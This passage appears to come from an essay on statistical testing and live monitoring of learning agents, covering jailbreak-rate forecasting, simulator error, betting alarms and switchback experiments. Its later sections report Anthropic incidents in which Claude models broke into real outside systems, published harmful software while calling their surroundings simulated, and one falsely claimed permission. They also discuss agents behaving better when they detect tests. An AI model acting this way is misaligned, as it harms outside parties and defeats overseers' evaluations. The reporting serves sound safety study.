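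Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, a pattern suggested by the statistics of extreme values. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 1.7% of the time. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

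The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict how likely the most successful of 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts was to work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

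A factor of ten is a large error, but the rule of three is much less informative here. If each of 900 test prompts got one harmless answer, the rule would still allow about 300 harmful answers in 90,000. The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts in deployment as in the test, which an attacker has strong reason to avoid. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, while popular models answer billions of requests a day.

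*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study it before release. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. The baseline is little help with a behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.

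### When the agent keeps learning

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. If a learning agent's chance of failure at step t is p_t, given that it has not failed before, the chance of n clean steps is approximately

exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)).

If an agent has had no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probabilities of its past steps add up to no more than about 3. This puts no limit on the risk at the next step. For example, a heating controller might keep its tanks below 80 degrees for 299 days, then learn from gas prices that hotter water is cheaper to store and heat the tanks to 90. The first 299 days contain no evidence about what happens at 90 degrees.

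Butler and Finelli mention this problem in a footnote. If the failure probability changes during a mission, they write, engineers would have to test the system separately at each point in time. Butler and Finelli had already found testing hopeless even when the probability is constant. A simulator makes this easier because engineers can run the whole learning process and count each complete run as one trial. To limit the risk of a 90-day deployment to 1%, they would need 299 runs without a failure, or about 74 years of simulated operation. That record would not cover a 91st day if the owner kept the controller running.

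Testing a snapshot of the agent gives a guarantee for that snapshot only. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to bound the probability that a policy breaks a safety rule. The bound applies to the policy at one moment in training, so it does not cover the policy the agent has after another update. It also assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those the same policy will produce in deployment.

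Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old driving record counts after a software update. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the assessor with 90% prior confidence, and its maker then changes the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million the original version needed. This happens because the assessor's prior confidence was in the old version, and for the new one the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

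If a learning agent updates every day and each update has a 1% chance of making it worse, then after 90 updates the assessor can guarantee only 10% confidence that it is no worse than the version they tested. At that point, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a worst-case confidence of zero, however long the record without failures. An assessor who could show that updates never raise the risk could keep using the old record. Most updates will probably be improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a deliberate bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards, and an agent that updates daily will have changed again by then.

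A designer can avoid part of the problem by keeping some of the system fixed while the rest learns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, could keep a car's overall failure rate low and roughly constant while the rest changes. They call this only a first approximation, because the failures that the safety subsystem has to catch change as the learning part changes. Suppose a boiler's cut-off valve fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the controller overheats the boiler once a year, the valve will fail about once in 1,000 years. If the controller learns to run the boiler so hot that the valve has to act every day, it will fail about once every three years.

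## Whether simulated runs stand for the live one

The 299 clean runs that limit the chance of a cracked boiler to 1% are runs of a simulator. The limit applies to the real plant only if the live run is one more draw from the same distribution. Let P be the probability of a crack in the simulator and Q the probability in the plant. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than d, then

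Q ≤ P + d.

With P = 1% and d = 5%, the live run's limit is 6%. Another million clean simulated runs would bring P close to zero, but the limit would still be at least 5%. To reduce d, the engineers have to learn more about the plant.

The live run can differ from the tests because the simulator models the plant inaccurately, the agent reaches states that no test run visited, or the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

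### Where a simulator's errors come from

Engineers often fit a simulator to records of how people ran the real system. In *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study what goes wrong when those people knew something the records leave out. Suppose a plant's operators lit the second boiler whenever the foreman phoned to say a big job was coming. The records show the boiler coming on and demand for heat rising, but not the phone call. A simulator fitted to these records may predict that lighting the boiler raises demand.

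An unrecorded fact like the phone call is part of the *hidden state*. Parikh and colleagues split the simulator's error into three parts:

- **Lost history.** The simulator predicts from the current observed state alone, although earlier observations contain clues about the hidden state. Parikh and colleagues treat this part as negligible, on the assumption that the effects of past hidden states fade.
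- **Shift.** The hidden state was related to the records in one way when people collected them and is related to the observed state in another way now. Either the operators' choices depended on it, or it has drifted since.
- **Misspecification.** The simulator's equations can't express what the plant does, or its builders had too little data to fit them well.

Let r_h and r_m be the largest errors in expected reward due to shift and misspecification, and p_h and p_m the corresponding errors in the probabilities of the next state. R is the maximum reward per step and γ is the discount factor. Leaving lost history aside, the simulator's forecast of a policy's total discounted reward is wrong by at most

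2(r_h + r_m)/(1 − γ) + 2γR(p_h + p_m)/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. An error of 0.01 in expected reward adds at most 2 to the bound, while an error of 0.005 in the next-state probabilities adds up to 99. This is a worst case, but it shows why small errors in predicting an action's next state can matter more than small errors in predicting its reward.

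A live experiment can remove the shift. If the engineers choose at random for a while whether to light the boiler, their choice doesn't depend on the foreman's call, so the new records show the boiler's own effect. After n trials of an action in a given state, the remaining error for that action and state shrinks as 1/√n. The error doesn't change for actions and states that the experiment didn't cover.

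Live data can help with misspecification if engineers are willing to give up the simulator's equations. A simulator that treats a tank as one uniform body of water can't reproduce a hot layer at the top, however many readings the engineers use to tune it. But with enough readings from one situation, they can use the measured average there instead of the simulator's prediction, or they can write a better model of the tank. For these engineers, Parikh and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say that live data do nothing for misspecification and conclude that an experiment is not worth running if most of the error is of this kind.

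### What passive observation never finds

The engineers could deploy the policy that performed best in simulation and leave it unchanged. They could also let it update *passively*, learning from whatever it sees but always taking the action that currently looks best. Or they could set aside part of the live run for experiments and use the simulator to choose them.

Parikh and colleagues divide the possible gain from the experiments into two parts. The *local gap* is the reward available from better actions in states that the simulator's policy already visits. A passive learner eventually closes this gap because every visit supplies more data. The *reachability gap* is the reward available only by going to other states. If those states look unrewarding in the simulator, the passive learner never visits them or gets the data that would change its estimate.

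Their proof uses a chain of k moves, like the combination of a lock, with a reward at the end. The simulator models every move correctly but understates the final reward. If the simulated reward is a fifth of the true one, the passive learner's loss is at least 80% of the maximum reward for one step, however far beyond k steps it plans. Parikh and colleagues extend the result to some chains with random moves and to several common learning methods, but it is still a conjecture for passive learners in general.

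They illustrate the two gaps with invented examples, running each policy 30 times. In the first, an operator stocks five vending machines using a simulator that captures only 39–47% of the demand at two of them. The operator can't see the missing demand directly, because a sold-out machine records no further customers. The table gives each policy's earnings as a percentage of what a planner who knew the true demand would earn.

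| Policy | 100 days | 400 days | 800 days | 1,600 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's policy, unchanged | 89.0 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 37.7 |
| Passive updating | 89.0 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| Experiments first | 76.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 75.3 |

The experiments lose 12 points over the first 100 days and take about two years to make up the loss. Even at 1,600 days, the confidence interval for the experimental policy implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs. An operator with one run could expect to gain about five points on average, but the result can easily vary by three times as much.

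In the second example, eight teams test people for HIV in a city divided by a wall with a single gap. The simulator's data come from clinics on one side. The other side has a cluster where 30% of people are infected, but the simulator's estimate is 2%. Over 400 days, the passive learner crossed the gap in fewer than 5% of runs and found 58% as many cases as a planner who knew where the infections were. Posterior sampling found 77% as many, because its random draws sometimes made the far side look worth a visit. A policy that planned experiments found 85%.

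That policy chooses the experiments that most reduce the uncertainty about a target policy's value. In the simplest version, where only the rewards are uncertain, each action in each state contributes

g²/(1/σ² + nτ)

to this uncertainty. Here g is how much the policy's predicted value changes per unit of error in that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's estimate, n is the number of live trials, and τ is one divided by the variance of the noise in a trial. Suppose τ = 1. For an action with g = 10 and σ = 1, the first trial lowers the contribution from 100 to 50. For an action with g = 1 and σ = 3, it lowers it from 9 to 0.9. The experimenters should therefore test the first action, even though the simulator is less sure about the second.

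This is how the policy came to look for the hidden cluster although the simulator was confident that there was little to find. Infections spread between the two sides, so an error about one side affects the forecast for the other. The method needs a simulator that is roughly right about which states lead to which, but its numbers can be far off. (Parikh and colleagues also offer a quicker index for ranking experiments. It multiplies each score by how often the simulator's policy visits the state, so it gives zero to every state on the far side of the wall.)

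A testing team that visits the wrong neighbourhood loses a few days, but following the same advice could ruin a heating plant, because the framework counts total reward and has no separate protection against traps. If the unvisited state is a boiler at 90 degrees, the agent has to press the untried button to close the reachability gap.

### Testing the training process in many worlds

An engineer who doubts one simulator can build many different ones. Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes doing this for the whole process that produces an AI system. He made the proposal in a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, which was loosely based on a 2021 paper.

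The testers evaluate the human-written program that trains a model, not the finished model's weights. They run this program from the beginning in many simulated worlds. Each world has its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants, so the training program produces a different model in each. Each world also has a small program that checks whether the result was a failure. Failure could mean unfairness, an AI that takes control, or a malicious inhabitant who uses the AI to kill everyone. Since no real people get hurt, the testers can let each world keep running and observe the long-term consequences.

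The guarantee has the same form as the one for failure-free records, with worlds in place of trials. If 299 randomly drawn worlds all turn out well, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1% in new worlds from the same distribution. Each world requires a complete training run. Kalai acknowledges that this is expensive and that making it efficient is an open problem.

Kalai's main caveat is that the real world has to be a "plausible sample" from the distribution. He still prefers a broad range of simulated worlds to one careful imitation of ours, because a single inaccurate simulation gives no guarantee, while a broad range may at least expose some problems. He also warns that the simulators could be too strict or too simple.

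A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate among worlds like ours if such worlds are rare in the distribution. Suppose worlds that resemble ours in the relevant respects make up a share w of the distribution. If the overall failure rate is at most ε, the failure rate among those worlds can be as high as ε/w. With ε = 1% and w = 2%, the training process could fail in half of them. If w is zero, the tests provide no evidence about our world. Testers can't measure w, so they can only argue for its value from what they know about the real world and about why training goes wrong.

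### Can an alignment design carry over?

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) makes the more ambitious proposal that developers build AI systems with something like human empathy and refine the design by testing it in sealed simulations, much as other engineers improve a product over many safe trials. The tests would range from simple checks of altruism to whole worlds, with magic in place of advanced technology, where many agents compete until one gains absolute power. That agent might then have to choose whether to sacrifice itself to revive and empower all the others.

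Critics objected that the real world contains computers and simulations and the simulated worlds would not, so an AI that left the simulation would be in unfamiliar territory. Defenders replied that no trained AI would leave, because developers would keep only the design and use it to train new agents in the real world. They compared the design to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, which works on encyclopedia articles, news, video and the game of Go, though nobody tested it on each one in advance. They also pointed out that the human genome has hardly changed in 2,000 years, and that people still love and help one another in a world their ancestors wouldn't recognise.

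The transformer is a good example of a design that carries over to new kinds of data, but people could try it on each kind and discard the failures. The people in the second example have mostly lived among others about as powerful as themselves. The record of those who gained absolute power is less encouraging, and the final tests are about that case.

Another objection was that some changes appear only in larger systems. An AI trained in a simulated world might never encounter the physical computer it runs on. In the real world, it could discover that computer and learn that it can alter parts of itself that its designers had assumed were fixed. A defender replied that people long believed mind and matter were separate and coped with learning otherwise, so a powerful AI should cope too. This reasonably answers the worry that the AI would be confused, but it doesn't show that the AI's values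 would stay the same once it could edit them.

Some critics accepted that a perfect design might be found this way, but said developers would still have to implement it correctly on the first try that mattered. A defender replied that implementation would mostly mean running the same code again. But the training data would be new, and someone would have to decide whose values the AI should learn, which the defender considered a separate problem.

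The hardest objection to answer concerns how capable the AIs inside the simulation should be. If they are much weaker than the system developers eventually want, the tests may miss whatever changes with greater ability. If they are equally capable, developers must contain them and worry that they are only pretending to be good. A defender replied that an AI can't escape from a simulation it doesn't know it is in. Developers would then have to keep a highly capable AI from suspecting that it is in one, while making its world realistic enough for the test to be worth running. By 2026, language models readily suspected they were in a simulation even when they weren't.

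### When the agent takes its situation for a test

Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, but does something harmful 10% of the time when it thinks its situation is real. Testers would see harm in 0.5% of trials. If the agent recognises the live run as real, the chance of harm there is 10%, or 20 times as high. More trials would give testers a more precise estimate of the rate of harm in tests, not in the live run.

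In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic expects that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better in them. But in its own measurements, models did harm while stating that their surroundings were fake. It built a simulated security exercise that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

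In every harmful run, the model had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often, and were less likely to do harm when they did.

These figures don't show that the belief caused the harm, since a model that would have continued its task anyway might adopt the belief as an excuse. An experiment on an unreleased research model comes closer to showing cause. The researchers returned the model to a point in an earlier run where it was attacking a real company, and wrote the start of its next thought. When they wrote that the company was real, the model always stopped within ten turns. When they wrote that everything was simulated, it never did,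 and with a neutral thought it stopped 14% of the time.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

That earlier run was one of several in which Claude models got into real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents on July 30, and the September assessment added a fourth. All four took place in exercises where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

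The models came to different conclusions about where they were:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but decided that it wasn't. One of its reasons was that the computers' calendars said 2026.
- **The research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It broke into another company's system, then recognised the company as real and stopped.
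- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The two shared a name, and the model could reach the company from the exercise network.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated outside machines as part of the exercise. It had broken its own target by accident and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work.

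In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed and had, "arguably reasonably", taken what they found for a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It still found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

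When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. This difference is part of the case for bias, but the copies were asked about each piece, while the original often didn't discuss the question. The original had also been told that it had no internet access.

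That instruction could mislead even an unbiased reasoner, and so could the model's training, much of which is simulated. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 of an agent's past situations were simulated. If it then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real system than in a simulated one, it should still be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that such training may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

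The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that it was connected to a live system on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

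The model's stated beliefs also changed in a suspicious order. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. When it published the software some 1,300 actions later, it almost never acknowledged this, although it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggest that it had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The replays matter more to an owner, because a model that goes ahead whether or not it thinks a target may be real is dangerous.

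Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which kept engaging with the company's system in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator ended it. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted.

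### One good stop

One of the few encouraging facts in the July report was that the research model, Anthropic's latest, had stopped on its own. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. When the researchers later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run was probably lucky.

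Nobody knows how long an unlucky run would have lasted. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and will stop eventually. If whatever keeps it going at one moment also keeps it going at the next, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

Instructions also have less effect in long runs. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in the incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a short test would have greatly overestimated how well a model would obey such an instruction in those runs.

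Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, which was the situation the models faced. The tests also failed to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had trained on early exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers this a mistake.

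Anthropic has since added such situations to its tests, including the exercise in which the two newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs. Those models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. A simulated exercise can't fully determine which is true, and Anthropic can't responsibly test the models on real companies to find out.

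## What can be tested while the live run is under way

Once the heating controller is running the real plant, tests can use the plant's own readings and don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But there is only one sequence of readings, and statisticians usually judge a test by how often it would be wrong over many repetitions. The owner needs tests that work on a single sequence, even if someone checks the results every day and steps in.

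### Judging forecasts by what happened

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed this sort of approach and called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". Suppose that each morning a program forecasts the probability that the tanks will fall below 60 degrees that day. The prequential principle, as Dawid and Vovk state it in *Prequential probability*, allows a test of the program to use only the forecasts it issued and what then happened. The test can't depend on how the program arrived at its forecasts or on what it would have forecast in a milder winter.

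If each forecast is right given everything that came before it, the number of cold days should be close to the sum of the forecasts. With a forecast of 10% on each of 100 days, we should expect about 10 cold days, give or take 3, and 25 would be strong evidence that the program's forecasts are too low. This test works even if the days depend on one another and the controller keeps learning, because each new forecast can take both into account.

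*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats Dawid's example of a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 forecasts between 1972 and 1976. To check them, we can collect every occasion when the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained, then do the same for 40% and so on. The forecaster did very well on this check, which doesn't require rerunning the weather. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle "rather vague", but adds that with a sequence of forecasts and outcomes "there is nothing bigger to do the comparison with".

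The check covers only the situations that came up. Like any failure-free record, 90 days without a cracked boiler do little to show whether the right daily forecast was 0.1% or 1%. Good forecasts also don't make a controller good, since it could correctly forecast that it is about to crack the boiler.

### Betting against a safety claim

The engineers can turn this comparison into an alarm by betting imaginary money against a claim about the controller. They start with a stake of 1 and choose bets that would not gain money on average if the claim were true. If the stake grows large anyway, the claim is probably false. They can choose each bet using anything they have seen so far.

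*Ville's inequality* limits the chance of a false alarm. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof needs only Markov's inequality. Suppose the engineers stop betting as soon as the stake reaches 20. They can't make unfavourable bets profitable by choosing when to stop, so their expected final stake is still at most 1, and the chance that it is 20 or more is at most 1/20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that Markov's inequality gives you at most an even chance of doubling your money in one fair bet, while Ville's inequality extends that limit to *ever* doubling it in a series of fair bets.

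If engineers repeated an ordinary test with a 5% error rate every day for as long as the plant ran, they would almost surely get a false alarm eventually.

Suppose the claim is that the controller fails in at most 1% of trials, whatever has happened before, and the engineers suspect that the rate is 5%. A trial might be one day, and a failure might be a day when the water got too cold. After each failure they multiply the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and after each success by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

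0.01 · 5 + 0.99 · (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the bet is fair, and at lower rates it loses money. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%. (It is actually about 2.9%, because a failure usually carries the stake well past 20.)

Two failures trigger the alarm if at most 5 successes came before the second. Three failures trigger it if at most 44 successes came before the third, and each further failure raises that limit by about 39. If the true failure rate is 5%, the alarm takes between 73 and 112 trials on average, and the plant will have failed about four or five times by then.

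The engineers can miss a smaller breach. At a failure rate of 2%, the claim is false, but the stake still tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. They could put half the stake on a second bet designed for that rate. This would usually catch the problem, but only after about 1,000 trials.

A good record also makes this alarm slow to react. After 299 successes the stake has shrunk to about 4 millionths, and the controller would have to fail ten times in a row to set off the alarm. This is a serious weakness when the agent is still learning and its risk can change suddenly. One remedy is to divide the original stake into 1,000 equal parts and begin betting with one more part before each trial. The total still obeys Ville's inequality, and five failures in a row would now set off the alarm. However, the alarm would take longer to detect a controller that was bad from the start.

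*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that betting tests often lose a good deal of power in experiments of a known length, and proposes instead predicting the result an ordinary test would give at the end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) keeps the betting test but lowers its threshold for engineers who commit to a final trial in advance. They can still stop early, but the limit on false alarms may fail if they continue past that trial. Keeping the threshold at 20 preserves the limit for an owner who may want to leave the controller running.

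### When the first failure is fatal

In the example above, a single failure cannot trigger the alarm, because it multiplies the stake by at most 5. If a failure means a cracked boiler, an alarm afterwards would also be useless. The engineers have to watch for *precursors* instead, such as days when the boiler exceeds 80 degrees or the emergency cut-off activates.

When a precursor should almost never happen, one occurrence can be enough to justify an alarm. Suppose the claim is that the cut-off acts on at most one day in 10,000, and an alarm goes off the first time it acts. If the claim is true, the chance of a false alarm in the first 512 days is less than 5%. If the claimed rate were 1% of days, that chance would stay below 5% for only five days.

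The test shows whether the precursor happens too often, but engineers have to estimate how often it leads to a crack from the physics of the boiler or from other boilers that cracked. The controller might also find a way to do damage that has no precursor on the list. For example, if it loses reward whenever a thermometer reads above 80, it could learn to overheat a part of the tank that has no thermometer. The warning is useful only if the engineers have time to hand control to a mentor or to the plant's old controller.

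### Error rates that hold on any sequence

The engineers can also adjust their forecasts to keep errors at a chosen rate, instead of testing a claim. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for forecasts that give a range, such as "between 62 and 66 degrees". Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width of the range by ranking past errors. This works if the data are exchangeable, but readings are not exchangeable when the plant ages and the agent running it learns.

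Let α be the target error rate, say 10%, and let α_t be the rate the method aims for at step t. After each step it makes the change

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the temperature fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. After a miss, α_t falls by 0.0045 and the next range tends to be wider. After a hit, it rises by 0.0005 and the next range tends to be narrower.

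They prove that, starting from α_1 = 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005 · T) = 181/T.

The bound doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary picks the temperatures. The proof relies on α_t not drifting far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the range includes every possible temperature, so the method can't miss, and above 1, the range is empty, so it must miss. This limits the sum of the adjustments, which in turn limits the gap between the number of misses and its target.

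Over a three-day run of 1,440 steps, the bound allows 144 + 181 = 325 misses, or 23% of steps. Over 90 days it allows misses on at most 10.4% of steps. But the misses can be consecutive. Suppose the forecasts get steadily more accurate for 1,800 steps, a little under four days, so that α_t climbs from 0.1 to 1. The method could then miss 223 times in a row, for more than eleven hours, and still satisfy the bound.

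This is the worst case, and the method did much better on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a version that didn't adapt failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept its error rate near 10%. But they measured that rate over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, in which 50 misses would be normal, so it doesn't show whether many of those misses came in the same fortnight. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers the average over the stream and not each forecast. It is therefore of little use to an owner who would be ruined by one badly wrong forecast.

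### Comparing two controllers in one plant

The owner may also want to know whether the new controller is better than the old one. With many plants, engineers could run each controller in half of them. With one plant, they can run a *switchback experiment*, in which they toss a coin every morning to decide which controller runs that day and later compare the two sets of days. Without the coin toss, someone might use the new controller mostly in mild weather, which would bias the comparison.

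The controller used one day can affect the next day's results. If the old controller leaves the tanks hot at midnight, the new one has less heating to do that morning. Statisticians call this *carry-over*, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to work by Cochran in 1939. The usual remedy is to drop the readings from the first hours after each switch. If the effect lasts half a day and a coin toss picks the controller each day, this discards half the readings from any day that follows a change. Tossing the coin every three days instead discards only a sixth of the readings from a three-day block that follows a change, but leaves a third as many coin tosses.

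Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how much it helps to drop the readings taken just after each switch, for systems where the influence of the past decays exponentially and the mixing time is therefore limited. If all readings are kept, the error of the comparison shrinks only as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes a run eight times as long. Dropping the readings after each switch brings the rate close to T^(−1/2), so halving the error takes a run about four times as long.

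The number of coin tosses also limits the evidence, however many readings there are. A three-day trial with daily switching has 1,440 steps but only eight possible schedules. Even if the new controller does better in every comparison, a test based only on the coin tosses can't give a p-value below one in eight. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops tests of this kind that remain valid with carry-over if the experimenters know how long it lasts.

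Most methods assume that the effect ends. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes two common versions of this assumption, in which the effect either stops after a fixed time or fades geometrically. A permanent effect fits neither version. Suppose the new controller cracks the boiler on day 10 of a 90-day experiment, and the crack adds 50 euros to the cost of every later day. The old controller runs on about half of those days, so the extra cost falls on both controllers almost equally. The experimenters would see little difference between the controllers, although the new one had cost the owner about 4,000 euros.

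They might notice the jump in costs on day 10, but because it happened only once, the coin tosses can't show whether the new controller caused it or the boiler was about to crack anyway. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to find out how long carry-over lasts, but no series of switches can uncover an effect that never goes away after the first switch.

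In a switchback experiment, what the new controller learns has a permanent effect. When it takes over again on Thursday, it still has what it learned on Tuesday, so the experiment averages over a controller that keeps changing. The controller may also learn less than it would if it ran the plant the whole time. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists both significant carry-over and rapidly changing systems among the cases where switchbacks may be unsuitable.

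### Estimating what another policy would have earned

*Off-policy evaluation* goes further and estimates the value of a policy that never ran, using the log of one that did. The basic method gives more weight to the parts of the log that the other policy would have been likely to produce. If the logged policy b chose action a in state s and the other policy is π, that step gets the weight

π(a | s) / b(a | s),

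and a sequence of steps gets the product of its weights.

Suppose the logged controller tossed a coin at each of ten steps to decide whether to light the boiler, and π would always light it. The log matches π with probability 1/1,024. The reward is weighted by 1,024 if they match and by zero otherwise. The estimate is right on average over the ensemble, but an owner with one log will almost certainly get an estimate of zero.

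A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the log only to correct the model's errors, so it varies much less if the model is good. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that such an estimate is unbiased even from one trajectory, as long as the logged policy could have taken any action the other policy might take. But an unbiased estimate is only right on average over the possible runs. *An Incremental Off-policy Search in a Model-free Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that the quality of an estimate from a single trajectory depends on which trajectory the logged policy produced.

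Evaluating a policy from logged data gets much harder as the horizon grows. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gives a number of independent trajectories that is enough for an accurate estimate under certain assumptions. That number grows with the seventh power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 128. More data from the logged policy does not help evaluate an action that the policy never takes.

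The estimate works best when each decision has only a short-lived effect, as in a bandit problem. Each step is then a separate small trial that needs only its own weight, and no weight exceeds 5 if b gives every action a probability of at least 0.2. Phone reminders come close to being a bandit problem.

### Two learning algorithms in health trials

Medical researchers have used learning algorithms in trials that they couldn't restart. Two examples are HeartSteps, which encourages people with high blood pressure to be more active, and Oralytics, which encourages dental patients to brush their teeth.

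| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 79 |
| Decision | Send an activity suggestion or not | Send a brushing prompt or not |
| Decisions per day | 5 | 2 |
| Days per person | 90 (in the analysis) | 70 |
| Learner | A separate one for each person | One shared by everyone |
| Updates | Every night | Every week |

HeartSteps ran its algorithm separately for each of 91 people, so it provides 91 runs. Oralytics had one learner, so it counts as one run here, although that learner made about 11,000 decisions.

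The Oralytics and HeartSteps researchers fixed nearly everything before their trials began. The Oralytics algorithm was part of the trial's public registration, because other scientists couldn't interpret the results if someone kept adjusting it. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes how the Oralytics designers used brushing data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. They also ran a pilot with ten participants. HeartSteps took its prior from a pilot study, and for the first week it sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25%. After that, the algorithm chose a probability between 20% and 80%. It never sent a suggestion to someone who seemed to be driving.

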